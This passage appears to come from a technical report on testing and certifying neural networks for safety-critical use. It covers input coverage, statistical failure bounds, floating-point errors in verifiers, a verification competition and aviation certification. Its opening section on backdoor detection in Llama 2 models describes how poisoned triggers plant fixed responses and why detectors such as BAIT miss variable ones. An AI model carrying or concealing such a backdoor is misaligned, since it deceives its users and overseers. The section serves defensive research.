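The first TrojAI round on language models used seven-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, and four teams separated the clean and infected models perfectly. One of the detectors, BAIT, searches for the planted response instead of the trigger. In these models the trigger produced a fixed sentence, and training had linked the sentence's words so strongly that the first word tended to produce the rest even without the trigger. BAIT appends each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary to several ordinary prompts and checks whether the same continuation becomes nearly certain every time. Across a wider set of models it had an average AUC of 0.98, while older search methods adapted to the task averaged 0.61.

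The perfect scores were fragile. Each backdoor in the round had to work more than 95 per cent of the time. When Reese and colleagues later ran the four best detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst was roughly as good as guessing. Twelve models are too few for a precise figure. In an earlier round on smaller question-answering models, less reliable backdoors made little difference, with a median fall in AUC of under 0.05.

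BAIT's method also depends on a fixed response. If a backdoor made a model write insecure code that was worded differently each time, there would be no single sentence to find. Reese and colleagues describe backdoor detection in large language models as unsolved despite the perfect scores, because the possible triggers include abstract topics and the course of a conversation. The programme did not test reasoning models, agents or models with more than seven billion parameters, which together make up most of what people use now.

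A simple classifier trained on a model's internal values can recognise when a backdoor is active. In tests on 40 language models, its median AUC was 0.993. But the testers needed examples containing the trigger to train it, so it can detect only backdoors that are already known.

Repair was harder for language models too. TrojAI scored each repair method by the share of the trigger's success it removed, multiplied by the share of the model's ordinary ability it kept. The best method for traffic signs scored at least 0.94 out of 1, while the top score on a late-2024 leaderboard for language models was 0.52.

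*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a more encouraging theoretical result for backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned training examples. Such a backdoor works only if the training procedure learns the condition that sets it off. A defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore repeat the procedure and learn the same condition. In experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, the defender could reconstruct the condition whenever the backdoor worked. This doesn't contradict Goldwasser and colleagues, whose attacker uses other routes into the model. It also leaves the initial problem unsolved, because a defender who suspects nothing has no examples of the trigger to learn from.

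Inspecting the training data is not a reliable alternative. Reese and colleagues describe attacks on image classifiers in which no single training example looks suspicious, and others that succeeded after poisoning as little as 0.005 per cent of the data.

### Unintended behaviour without a trigger

Engineers can measure structural coverage without guessing what kind of unwanted code to look for, but backdoor detection depends on a guess about what the unwanted behaviour looks like. Neural Cleanse, for example, looks for a small pattern that sends nearly every input to one class.

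Most accidental behaviour doesn't have that form. The blue line on the ground that turned up in the rules inferred from the runway network seemed to mislead its distance estimate in some scenes. There was no target class, and nothing suggests that the line would have the same effect everywhere.

The faulty alarm neuron, max(0, a + g + n − f − 2), is a harder case because it does have a trigger. Setting the flight input f to 1 always silences the alarm, and the mask covers only that one input. But setting the altitude to high, lowering the gear and switching on the override each silence it too, as required. The smallest mask that always silences the alarm therefore has size 1 in both the faulty network and a correct one.

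The outlier test can't help either. With only two classes, "sounds" and "silent", both mask sizes are equally far from their median, so if they differ, the anomaly index is always 1 ÷ 1.4826, or about 0.67. Neural Cleanse could therefore never flag this network, whatever its weights. An engineer could notice the flight number among the one-input masks, but would need the requirement to know that it is the input that doesn't belong.

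## Can covering the inputs replace covering the code?

A tester can also ignore the network's internal structure and measure how well the tests cover the conditions in which the network will operate. For the landing-gear alarm, the tester would check whether the tests include high and low altitudes, raised and lowered gear, and a range of flights. An engineer can understand a gap in this coverage without knowing what any neuron does.

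This approach also avoids a weakness of neuron coverage. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) shows that neuron coverage measures do not distinguish valid inputs from invalid ones. An invalid input to an ordinary program mostly exercises the code that rejects it, but in a network it can activate any neuron. A tester seeking a high score may therefore fill the test set with images that no camera would produce.

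### Four sets of inputs

"The inputs" can mean several things. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, define four sets, which they call spaces:

- The input domain contains everything the software can accept, such as every possible greyscale picture of 256 by 256 pixels.
- The operational domain contains what the network may receive in its intended use.
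- The failure domain contains what it may receive when another part of the system has failed.
- The adversarial domain contains what it may receive from an attacker, including adversarial examples.

A fly on the camera lens belongs to the operational domain because it comes from the environment, while a cracked lens belongs to the failure domain. Recordings of normal use supply operational inputs, but to find the failure inputs, engineers have to work out from the system's design which faults could reach the network. Some faults can't reach it, for example if the system discards pictures from a camera that has failed its self-test. For the faults that can, real inputs may be too expensive or dangerous to collect, so developers often have to generate them.

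Simple checks help, such as plotting how often each value occurs and looking for large regions with no data. But measuring completeness is an open problem for both the operational and adversarial domains, according to Ashmore and colleagues. Most proposed measures concern the operational domain.

### Covering combinations

Engineers describe the conditions under which a system is meant to work as its operational design domain. To measure coverage, they divide it into factors and give each factor a limited number of values. A driving system might have these:

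| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Weather | clear, rain, snow, fog |
| Light | day, dusk, lit night, unlit night |
| Road | motorway, main road, town street, country lane |
| Speed (km/h) | under 30, 30–60, 60–90, over 90 |
| Nearest road user | none, pedestrian, cyclist, vehicle |

Five factors with four values each give 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, but 16 well-chosen tests can cover every pair of values from different factors. There are ten ways to choose two factors and 16 pairs of values for each choice, which makes 160 pairs, and each test covers ten of them.

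*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) gives the general measure, for combinations of t values:

t-way coverage = (valid combinations that appear in the tests) ÷ (all valid combinations)

It also describes a version for comparing two data sets, which gives the share of combinations in the test data that are missing from the training data. A result of 0 means the test data contains no new combinations, and 1 means all its combinations are new.

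Pairs are usually enough for ordinary software because most failures involve only a few parameters, according to *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023). The faulty alarm neuron is an exception. It fails only when four conditions hold together, and these five tests cover every pair of values without combining all four:

| Test | Altitude low | Gear up | No override | Flight 417 | Required result |
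|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | no | silent |
| 2 | no | yes | yes | yes | silent |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | yes | silent |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | yes | silent |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | no | alarm sounds |

The faulty neuron passes all five tests, although three of them take place on flight 417. Eight tests can cover every combination of three values and still miss the fault. Only testing all 16 combinations is certain to expose it.

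One test per combination is also weak evidence, because a network may recognise one cyclist in fog and miss another. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka therefore give each value a weight and require more tests for the combinations that matter most (*Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, 2018).

Two small trials by Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, show what such a measure can miss. In a trial on stop signs, the covered scenarios did not include snow. When they added artificial snow to the pictures, the share of stop signs that the network missed rose from 3.3 to 32.6 per cent. In the other trial, a network marked the railway track in pictures taken from trains and trams. The test set covered 712 of 714 pairs of labels, or 99.7 per cent, but the only weather labels were sunny, rainy and cloudy, so the absence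 of fog did not lower the coverage score. With artificial fog, the network's accuracy score, which measures how well the marked areas overlap the true ones, fell from 57.7 to 43.9 per cent. Real fog might have a different effect.

### Letting a program find the factors

A program can also learn the factors from the data, which removes the need for a list. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, do this in three steps:

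1. Train a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses each picture into a few numbers and a decoder rebuilds the picture from them.
2. Divide the range of each number into k sections that contain equal shares of the training pictures. With d numbers, this creates kᵈ boxes.
3. Encode the test pictures and count the boxes they reach.

coverage = (boxes that contain at least one test) ÷ kᵈ

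One illustration represented each handwritten digit with two numbers and divided each number's range into ten sections, which made 100 boxes. A test set of 45 digits reached 34 of them. The testers had deliberately left out every 2 and 6, and decoding the empty boxes produced pictures that revealed the omission.

Byun and colleagues then used seven numbers and five or six sections to select tests from a large pool, keeping only those that reached a new box. For digits, 7 to 8 per cent of the selected tests exposed a failure, compared with 11 or 12 per cent of tests chosen at random. For a network that steers a car, the method did much better than random selection, with 31 to 65 per cent against 16 or 17. The driving pictures in the pool came from different circumstances than the training data, which probably favoured a method that selects for variety. But simply choosing the pictures for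 which the network's predictions were least certain exposed failures in 56 to 78 per cent of tests.

The link between this kind of coverage and faults looks stronger in *TEASMA* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2023), which treats each group of similar mistakes as one fault. Across eight combinations of network and data set, the rank correlation between learned-feature coverage and the share of faults found was at least 0.99. However, the test sets varied in size, and larger sets usually cover more and find more faults, so the correlation may mostly reflect test set size.

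The relation also had a different shape for each network, so the same coverage score can correspond to different shares of faults found. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues therefore fitted a separate curve to each network's training data and used it to predict the share of faults that a new test set would find. The typical error was 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it fell to 0.09 when they replaced coverage with a mutation score, which measures how well the tests expose deliberately damaged copies of the network. In both cases, the true share counted only faults that the available test pictures could reveal.

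### Bounding the failure rate

A coverage score does not say how often a system will fail, but random testing can put a limit on that. Suppose a network fails a random test with probability p. The chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If this chance is below 5 per cent and the network does pass, we can reject that value of p with 95 per cent confidence. At the limit, (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so:

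p < about 3 ÷ n

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate is below one in a thousand, with 95 per cent confidence. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) gives the aviation target for a key component as one failure in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone, with the same confidence, would take about three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one aircraft or 34 years for ten thousand aircraft flying day and night.

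Even a good enough network will often fail a test. If its true failure rate is one in 2,000 and the limit is one in 1,000, it has only a 22 per cent chance of passing 3,000 tests in a row. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives a formula for planning a test that allows some failures:

n ≥ (z₁√(p(1 − p)) + z₂√(p₀(1 − p₀)))² ÷ (p₀ − p)²

Here p₀ is the limit, p is the expected rate, and z₁ and z₂ depend on the accepted risks of rejecting a good network and accepting a bad one. If both risks are 5 per cent, z₁ and z₂ are 1.645, and the example needs about 31,500 tests.

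These calculations rest on three assumptions:

- The tests are independent. Ten hours of video at 30 pictures a second contain over a million pictures, but neighbouring pictures are nearly identical, so they are far from a million separate tests.
- The tests are a random sample of what the network will meet, and neither the network nor its surroundings change afterwards. Retraining sets the count back to zero.
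- The labels are right. If the person who labels the pictures overlooks the same pedestrian as the network, a failure counts as a pass.

Wiesbrock shows how much measured accuracy depends on the choice of sample, using a classifier that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94 per cent, but one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86 per cent. If the sample matches the ratio of cats to dogs in Germany, about four to three, the accuracy is 90.7 per cent.

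Covering combinations of conditions tests fog about as often as sunshine, even if fog is much rarer in use. That helps to find failures but distorts the estimate of how often they will happen. Wiesbrock proposes assigning a probability to each combination, then either drawing tests in those proportions or reweighting existing results. Reweighting can't help with a combination that has no tests. The method works best if the network is equally likely to fail on any input within a combination, and Wiesbrock concedes that engineers can hardly ever divide the conditions finely enough to ensure this.

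### Samples that are not random

Goldman and Tsotsos subtitled their paper "Why You Will Never Have Enough Images". Researchers usually build an image collection by choosing some classes and gathering pictures for each from search engines or photographers. This isn't a random sample, since many pictures had no chance of being chosen. For an accuracy measured on such a collection:

expected squared error = (average ρ²) × (N − 1)/n × (1 − n/N) × σ²

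N is the number of pictures the network could meet, n is the number in the test sample, and σ² is the variance of the network's results, which is at most 1/4. The correlation ρ measures how strongly the selection favours pictures that the network gets right or wrong. In a random sample, the average ρ² is tiny and the error shrinks as n grows. In any other sample, ρ is unknown, and nobody can estimate it from the sample itself. The only general limit on ρ allows a squared error of up to about σ², however many pictures the sample contains.

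If the correlation ρ were 0.1, testing on half of all possible pictures would be no more accurate than testing on 100 random ones. But by Goldman and Tsotsos's own limit, ρ cannot be that high in a small sample. For a billion pictures out of 10²⁰, it cannot exceed about 0.000003. Their conclusion that a tester would need 5 × 10¹⁹ of those 10²⁰ pictures to get within five percentage points therefore does not follow. A small collection might be quite accurate, but its size is no assurance of that. They cite a non-random survey of 250,000 people that was no more accurate than a random sample of ten.

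Random samples are available in some settings. A hospital could test a network on every X-ray it takes in a year, and the result would apply to that hospital as long as its X-rays stayed much the same. Applying the result to other hospitals would require further assumptions.

### A certificate for a black box

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, want regulators to certify networks on statistical evidence. A regulator would first fix an acceptable failure probability and the range of conditions to which it applies. The developer would then estimate the failure rate without needing access to the weights:

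1. Draw random pictures from one category, such as "pedestrian", and keep those that the network classifies correctly.
2. Make many randomly altered copies of each picture, for example with glare or sensor noise.
3. Record the highest score that any wrong class receives for each copy.
4. Check that these scores follow a bell curve, if necessary after a mathematical transformation.
5. Calculate from the curve how likely a wrong class is to exceed a set score.
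6. Average the results over all the pictures, add a margin for sampling error and compare the total with the regulator's limit.

The curve from the fifth step gives a probability even for scores that no copy reached, so it can be used to estimate the rate of very rare failures. But that estimate depends on the far end of the curve, where there are few or no observations to check it. In one check on a language model, the method estimated a robustness of 94.44 per cent when the true figure was 94.61 per cent. The difference of 0.17 percentage points is small, but it is 1.7 million times as large as a failure rate of one in a billion.

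The margin in the last step comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution of results between 0 and 1:

n ≥ ln(1/α) ÷ (2t²)

Here t is the margin and α is the accepted risk that the true rate lies above it. Levy and Perl use the example of an automatic braking system with a limit of one failure in a billion hours. Even if we apply that hourly limit to each picture, a margin of one in a billion and a risk of 1 per cent require 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pictures. At a million pictures a second, that would take about 73,000 years. The example is only a proof of concept, and they leave certifying a real system to future work. They also warn that random copies may miss a narrow region of failures, so the method could certify an unsafe network.

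Goldman and Tsotsos's objection applies to the pictures in the first step but not to the altered copies, because a program generates the copies at random. Fixing the conditions in advance also answers part of the objection. For example, a railway could save pictures at random moments on one line. A certificate for that line could be based on this random sample, but only for failure rates far above one in a billion.

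However, the first step discards every picture that the network gets wrong, including any in which it misses a pedestrian from the start. The certificate therefore shows that the network's correct answers are stable, but not that the network is usually correct.

### Factors nobody listed

Input coverage can help with both aims. The missing snow in the stop-sign trial was a gap in the tests (Aim 1). A gap can also expose a missing requirement (Aim 2). If no test shows a cyclist in fog on an unlit road, an engineer can check the requirements for that case and may find none.

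But the people who list the factors may overlook the same things as the people who write the requirements. A team that lists only altitude, gear and override for the alarm can test all eight combinations and reach full coverage without testing flight 417. Learned factors are similarly limited by the training data. Training an autoencoder on ordinary digits doesn't push it to use one of its seven numbers for a white square in the corner, so a digit with the square may well fall into a box that other digits have already covered.

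A random sample of real operation does include unlisted factors, but only as often as they occur. Suppose the alarm works except on flight 417, which accounts for one in 5,000 of the situations in which it should sound. A random sample of 3,000 such situations has a 55 per cent chance of not including that flight, in which case the alarm passes every test. The resulting bound of one failure in a thousand would be correct, even though the alarm never works on flight 417.

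Wiesbrock describes a similar problem with a system that detects people on railway tracks. If it missed one light-skinned person in ten billion and one dark-skinned person in 50 million, it would still roughly meet a limit of one miss in 100 million on average. Testing each group separately solves this, but it is possible here only because someone thought to list skin colour as a factor.

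## Does a proof about a network hold for the running software?

A test runs the real program on a real computer, so its result reflects any effect the compiler, libraries and chip have on the calculation. Most proofs about networks concern a mathematical function that works with exact numbers, and no computer runs that function. A proof that the alarm sounds at every altitude below 500 feet therefore applies to the aircraft only if the program on board computes nearly the same thing as the function and the verifier worked correctly.

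### Rounding

Most networks run in a 32-bit floating-point format, which keeps about seven significant digits. Near 100,000,000 it can represent only every eighth whole number, so the computer rounds 100,000,001 back to 100,000,000. The order of operations then changes the answer:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

The same network can give slightly different outputs on two machines, or in two runs on the same machine. *TAO* (2025) lists three causes in deployed systems: sums whose result depends on the order of addition, software that merges several operations into one, and differences in how the computer schedules the work. A neuron may add up thousands of products, and the developer often can't control the order.

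Rounding can break a property even in a single line of code. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of ReLU:

softsign(x) = x ÷ (|x| + 1)

In exact arithmetic, the SoftSign function, x / (1 + |x|), never decreases as x increases. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, however, an x of 15 gives 0.9375, while an x of about 15.00000286 gives about 0.93749994. Adding 1 to the second number takes it past 16, where the format's numbers are twice as far apart, so the computer rounds the sum up and the division gives too small a result. A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic would correctly prove that SoftSign never decreases, but the program would still violate that property.

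### Two kinds of soundness

Attila Szász, Balázs Bánhelyi and Márk Jelasity distinguished theoretical from practical soundness in 2025. A verifier is theoretically sound if its limits always contain the output that exact arithmetic would give, and practically sound if they contain every output that the deployed program can produce. In the example with 100,000,000, limits of 0.99 and 1.01 would be theoretically sound, but not practically sound if the deployed program calculates 0.

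Some verifiers round their limits outward so that errors in the verifier's arithmetic can't make them too narrow. Szász and colleagues proved that this is not enough for practical soundness. They also tested several well-known verifiers on networks designed to behave differently in different computing environments, and every one gave wrong results. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already presented efficient ways to find false proofs by two verifiers.

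These were deliberate attacks, and a network that nobody has tampered with may be much safer. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested both cases against a certifier that relies on the network's Lipschitz constant, calculates in exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of correctness.

Murray found false certificates on three ordinary networks, which classify digits, clothing and small photographs, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. A search around the certified test images found none at the radii people normally use. Coarser arithmetic makes the problem larger. With 16-bit numbers, the radii rose to between 0.0004 and 0.009, where the upper figure is slightly more than a change of two of the 255 steps in one pixel's value.

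Murray then altered the weights so that rounding errors grew about a millionfold while the network's behaviour in exact arithmetic hardly changed. The digit network's accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found another image within the radius that the running network classified differently, which made those certificates false. The altered clothing network had 204 false certificates (2.5 per cent of those issued), and the altered photograph network had 370 (7.9 per cent). The search could have missed other false certificates.

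This offers some reassurance to developers who train their own networks, but their protection doesn't come from the exact-arithmetic certificate. The certificate looks the same for the ordinary network and the altered one because the certifier never examines rounding errors, which differ in size between the two. For a network bought from someone else, the danger resembles a backdoor, and a valid proof doesn't rule it out.

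### Proofs that allow for rounding

Murray's remedy is to calculate how far rounding could move the outputs anywhere within the radius, and to require a larger margin:

margin > L × ε + allowance for rounding

The margin is the top score minus a rival's score, and L limits how fast that difference can change as the input changes. If the margin is 0.50 and L × ε is 0.45, the prediction can be certified under exact arithmetic. Adding an allowance of 0.02 for rounding error keeps the total below the margin, but an allowance of 0.08 raises it to 0.53, and the certificate no longer holds. The method also has to show that no number becomes too large for the software's number format.

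The resulting certifier rejected every certificate that Murray had refuted, and it takes milliseconds per input. Its stricter checks lost few valid certificates except on the network for photographs, where measurements made before deployment recovered most of them. ERAN was the only other public verifier Murray knew of that allows for rounding in networks of this size. Its allowances were too large, so it lost most of its 32-bit certificates on most of the networks.

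The guarantee assumes that the computer rounds the result of each operation to the nearest number in the standard way. It excludes functions that need rounding, such as the smooth curves some networks use instead of ReLU. The experiments covered only networks in which every neuron in a layer connects to every neuron in the next. Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has checked the theory, but Murray ran a separate certifier, written in Python, that has no such proof.

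PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 verification competition, also accounts for floating-point errors. Its developers guarantee this for calculations on CPUs but not on GPUs, which PyRAT uses to speed up verification of larger networks. An engineer may therefore have to choose between speed and that guarantee.

Developers can also avoid floating-point numbers. Some safety-critical controllers have processors that handle only integers. In *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, Mistry, Saha and Biswas verify networks for these controllers by describing the calculation bit by bit, exactly as the processor performs it. Integer sums come out the same in any order as long as they don't overflow, so the problem with 100,000,000 disappears. But converting a network to integers changes it, so the engineer has to verify the converted version.

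### Verifying the code itself

The most direct approach would be to apply an ordinary software verifier to the C program that runs the network. These verifiers model floating-point arithmetic, so in principle they prove properties of the software rather than of an idealised function. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 problems with known answers, ranging from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. Each verifier had 15 minutes of processor time per problem.

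On average, the tools got 11 per cent right and 3 per cent wrong, and reached no conclusion on the rest. CBMC had the most correct answers, 371, but also 121 wrong ones. ESBMC had 162 correct answers and none wrong, though Manino and colleagues all help develop it. Nearly all the wrong answers were reports of bugs that did not exist, which waste time but don't certify a faulty program as safe. One tool, PeSCo, however, reported ten faulty programs as safe.

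Size was the main obstacle. The average tool solved 42 per cent of the problems on single layers but only 3 per cent of those on control networks taken from the neural network verification competition. These control networks are small for that competition, where specialised verifiers routinely handle far larger ones. Engineers can currently get a proof about the code or a proof about a network of useful size, but seldom both.

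### Testing the verifiers

A verifier is also a program, so it can have bugs. If it reports a false counterexample, anyone can catch the error by running the network on that input. A false proof is harder to catch because it comes with no input to test. The usual check is to compare the results of several verifiers, but this fails if they share a mistake.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) found in *SoundnessBench* that a verifier can "prove" a network robust when it is not. They trained 26 small networks to give wrong answers at chosen points and right answers nearby, which hides the wrong answers from the usual attacks. They then searched for the wrong answers with much stronger attacks and kept the 206 that these attacks also missed. Any verifier that "proved" a network robust around one of those points had to be wrong.

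Three of the four verifiers tested made such claims: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. The first two shared a library that handled average pooling incorrectly. Average pooling slides a window over the picture and replaces the values inside it with their average. The library treated every window as moving by its own width, so it gave wrong limits, without warning, when windows overlapped. On one network, both verifiers "proved" a property that was false. The library's developers have since fixed the error.

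The errors in Marabou had already affected a competition in 2023. It reported proofs for every problem in a set about vision transformers, but the organisers later found these proofs unsound. The fault seemed to come from its use of an outside solver, but Zhou and colleagues report that the exact cause remains unknown.

Two benchmarks in the competition are now designed to catch such errors. One is a version of SoundnessBench. Kaulen and colleagues disclosed that every problem in the 2025 version had a counterexample, so a developer could have passed by never reporting a proof. The 2026 version also includes properties that hold. The other benchmark is the set of 3-SAT puzzles, 50 with a solution and 50 without, for which the organisers know the right answers in advance.

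### How the competition treats wrong answers

The penalty of 150 points for a wrong answer cancels 15 right ones. If a tool is right with probability p, guessing pays when:

10p − 150(1 − p) > 0, or p > 0.9375

The penalty for wrong answers is a strong deterrent in a competition, but a tool that was wrong one time in 20 could still gain points by guessing. SobolBox, for example, searches for violations by sampling and optimisation, and may report that the property holds if it finds none. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound". These results still earned full marks on two benchmarks because nobody produced a counterexample.

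The rules for counterexamples became stricter in 2026. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance on the conditions in the specification, which in effect changed the problem. One tool could prove the original property while another found a counterexample to the loosened version, and both could count as correct. Ladner and colleagues describe the new procedure:

1. The input has to satisfy the specification exactly.
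2. The organisers run the network on that input with fixed software on an ordinary processor, and ignore the output that the tool reported.
3. If the result violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct and refutes any tool that claimed a proof.
4. If it does so only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool receives its points, but the counterexample can't refute anyone.

This makes the results reproducible, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a counterexample very close to the limit may be valid on one system and not on another. The reference program's output is also affected by rounding.

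There were 1,135 wrong answers or missing counterexamples in the 2026 main track:

| Tool | Correct answers | Wrong or missing |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 |
| Agate | 254 | 955 |

The other three tools, Bright, NNV and n2v, had no errors. Agate's total came largely from a late bug that made its counterexamples invalid. Excluding Agate, the tools gave about 24,100 correct answers and made 180 errors, or roughly one error in every 135 answers. The error counts include both false proofs and counterexamples that failed the check, so the rate of false proofs alone may be lower. The winner's only error was on SoundnessBench, a benchmark its own team had proposed.

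But the count of incorrect proofs can also be too low. An incorrect proof counts as correct unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. Counterexamples are hardest to find on problems where only one tool reports success. ACT's 200 transformer proofs received full marks, although no other tool produced more than 123 and the competition provided no way to tell whether ACT's proofs were correct.

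### The case of Vibecheck

A verifier's origin may be a poor guide to its reliability. Claude Code wrote the runner-up, Vibecheck, for two developers in two months, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. Vibecheck combines most of the methods that earlier teams developed over years, including linear relaxation, star sets and a fast search on a graphics processor. It had no recorded errors and the best score on SoundnessBench, while the older nnenum, from the same university, had 58 errors.

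This is impressive evidence of what a coding assistant can do, but it doesn't establish that Vibecheck is sound. The two developers could compare its answers with public benchmarks from earlier years, which would expose many mistakes. The comparison would not expose a false proof that no other tool can contradict, whether a person or a coding assistant wrote the code.

Even if every false proof had been detected, 1,947 proofs without an error would only support an error rate below about one in 650, by the same calculation as for a network that passes every random test. That calculation also assumes the benchmarks are a random sample of the problems an engineer will face. Trusting a verifier because of its test record therefore brings back the weakness of testing that the proof was meant to remove.

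### Qualifying a verifier

In civil aviation, developers must qualify a tool if it replaces or automates an activity that DO-178C requires and nobody checks its output. Qualifying a tool means showing that it reliably does what they depend on it to do. For a verifier, the main danger is that it fails to report an error. A good competition result would support the case for qualification, but developers must also state the tool's purpose, write requirements for it, test it against them and control its versions. A verifier that changes every few months is hard to qualify, and a large one whose authors have not read all its code may be even harder.

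Checkable proofs would make this much easier. For the earlier pair of neurons that limits a command to 0.5, the verifier could output the split at x = 0 and the limit it found in each case. Finding the split may take a long search, but a short program can confirm both limits in exact fractions and check that the two cases cover every input. Developers would then have to qualify only that program. A faulty proof would fail the check, so it would no longer matter whether a person or a coding assistant had written the verifier, or whether its library mishandled average pooling.

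Zhou and colleagues note that existing proof-producing methods are each tied to a particular verifier, so they can't check the results of most others. Ladner and colleagues name proofs for every verified property as a longer-term goal for the competition. A checked proof closes the gap between exact and floating-point arithmetic only if the proved statement includes an allowance for rounding error.

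Murray used Claude Code and ChatGPT to help with the ideas, the Rocq proofs and the Python certifier. Rocq checks every step of the proofs, so Murray could concentrate on whether the definitions, assumptions and final statements were the right ones. Rocq does not check the Python program, so confidence in it has to come from review and testing.

### Coverage of the program that runs the network

Structural coverage still works for the inference code, which loads the weights and performs the calculation. People wrote most of this code to exact requirements, such as "multiply each input by its weight, add the results and the bias, and replace a negative total with zero". If someone left the branch for flight 417 in this code, requirements-based tests would miss it, but the coverage record would show that it never ran. Tests and coverage can serve both Aim 1 and Aim 2 for the inference code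 alone.

Code coverage shows nothing about what the network has learned. The same tests gave full MC/DC for the alarm neuron's code whether the weight on the flight number was 0 or −1. Coverage also shows little about rounding. SoftSign is one line of code with no decisions, so a single test covers it completely, but a tester would have to compare two almost identical inputs to see the output fall as the input rises.

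For a function with a single 32-bit input, a tester can try all of the roughly 4.3 billion possible values. At a million tests a second, this would take 72 minutes, and comparing each result with the next would show every place where the output falls. Manino and colleagues used this kind of exhaustive testing to establish some of their known answers. Testing a function with two such inputs would take about 580,000 years at the same speed.

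For a whole network, developers can run the deployed program and a more precise reference version on the same inputs and compare the outputs. *TAO* uses a related idea to check calculations on unfamiliar hardware. It accepts a result if each operation stays within a tolerance derived from the rules of floating-point arithmetic and from measurements. Such comparisons can catch a wrong library, a badly converted weight or a miscompiled layer, none of which a proof about the original network would reveal. However, they are still tests and cover only the inputs used.

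## What do aviation authorities accept instead of structural coverage?

A civil aviation authority has to approve equipment before an aircraft may rely on it. For conventional software, manufacturers normally get approval by following DO-178C, which requires structural coverage at levels A to C. A manufacturer that wants to use a neural network has to agree with the authority on what to provide instead of structural coverage. The two main authorities are the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

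Both authorities have endorsed a statement of concerns from two industry standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in America, which concluded that traditional methods are not sufficient on their own. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) explains that a single test can achieve 100 per cent coverage of a network, since every input exercises every neuron to some degree. In a 2023 talk, *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Darren Cofer said that coverage of a network can't detect unintended behaviour, missing requirements or insufficient data.

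How much structural coverage an applicant has to replace depends on the assurance level. DO-178C requires none at level D, where a failure has only minor effects, so a network at that level needs no substitute. Level C requires statement coverage, and levels B and A require more.

### Learning assurance

EASA's answer is "learning assurance", a set of planned activities meant to show that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements leading down to code on one side and tests leading back up on the other. EASA adds a second V for the learning, which makes a W:

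1. Write the requirements for the part that contains the network, and define its operational design domain.
2. Collect data, check it, and divide it into training, validation and test sets.
3. Train the network, then verify it against its requirements before anyone builds the aircraft version.
4. Freeze the network and implement it in the aircraft's software and hardware, using the ordinary standards.
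5. Verify the implemented version again, and integrate it with the rest of the system.

Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper, from March 2024, breaks this down into numbered objectives. The ones that take over the role of coverage are:

| Objective | Evidence | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| DM-07, DM-08 | The data is complete, accurate and correctly labelled | Mainly Aim 1, but a gap can reveal a missing requirement |
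| LM-02, LM-05 | The network reaches its performance targets on independent data | Aim 1 |
| LM-04 | A numerical limit on how much worse it does on new inputs | Aim 1 |
| LM-10, IMP-11 | Requirements-based verification, first of the trained network and then of the implemented one | Aim 1 |
| Robustness objectives | Outputs stay stable under small changes and in adverse conditions | Aim 1, and a little of Aim 2 |
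| LM-06 | Converting the network for the aircraft does not degrade it | Aim 1 |
| EXP-02, EXP-03 | Explanations of the network that help to show the absence of unintended behaviour | Aim 2 |
| EXP-05 to EXP-07 | The system monitors its inputs, outputs and confidence in use | Neither in advance, but it can limit the harm |

LM-04 is the most mathematical of these. One way to obtain the limit starts from the network's size. If a network has W weights of 32 bits each, training could have produced at most 2^(32W) different networks. With n independent training examples and an accepted risk α, the simplest bound that holds for all of them at once is:

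error on new inputs ≤ error on training examples + √((22.2 × W + ln(1/α)) ÷ 2n)

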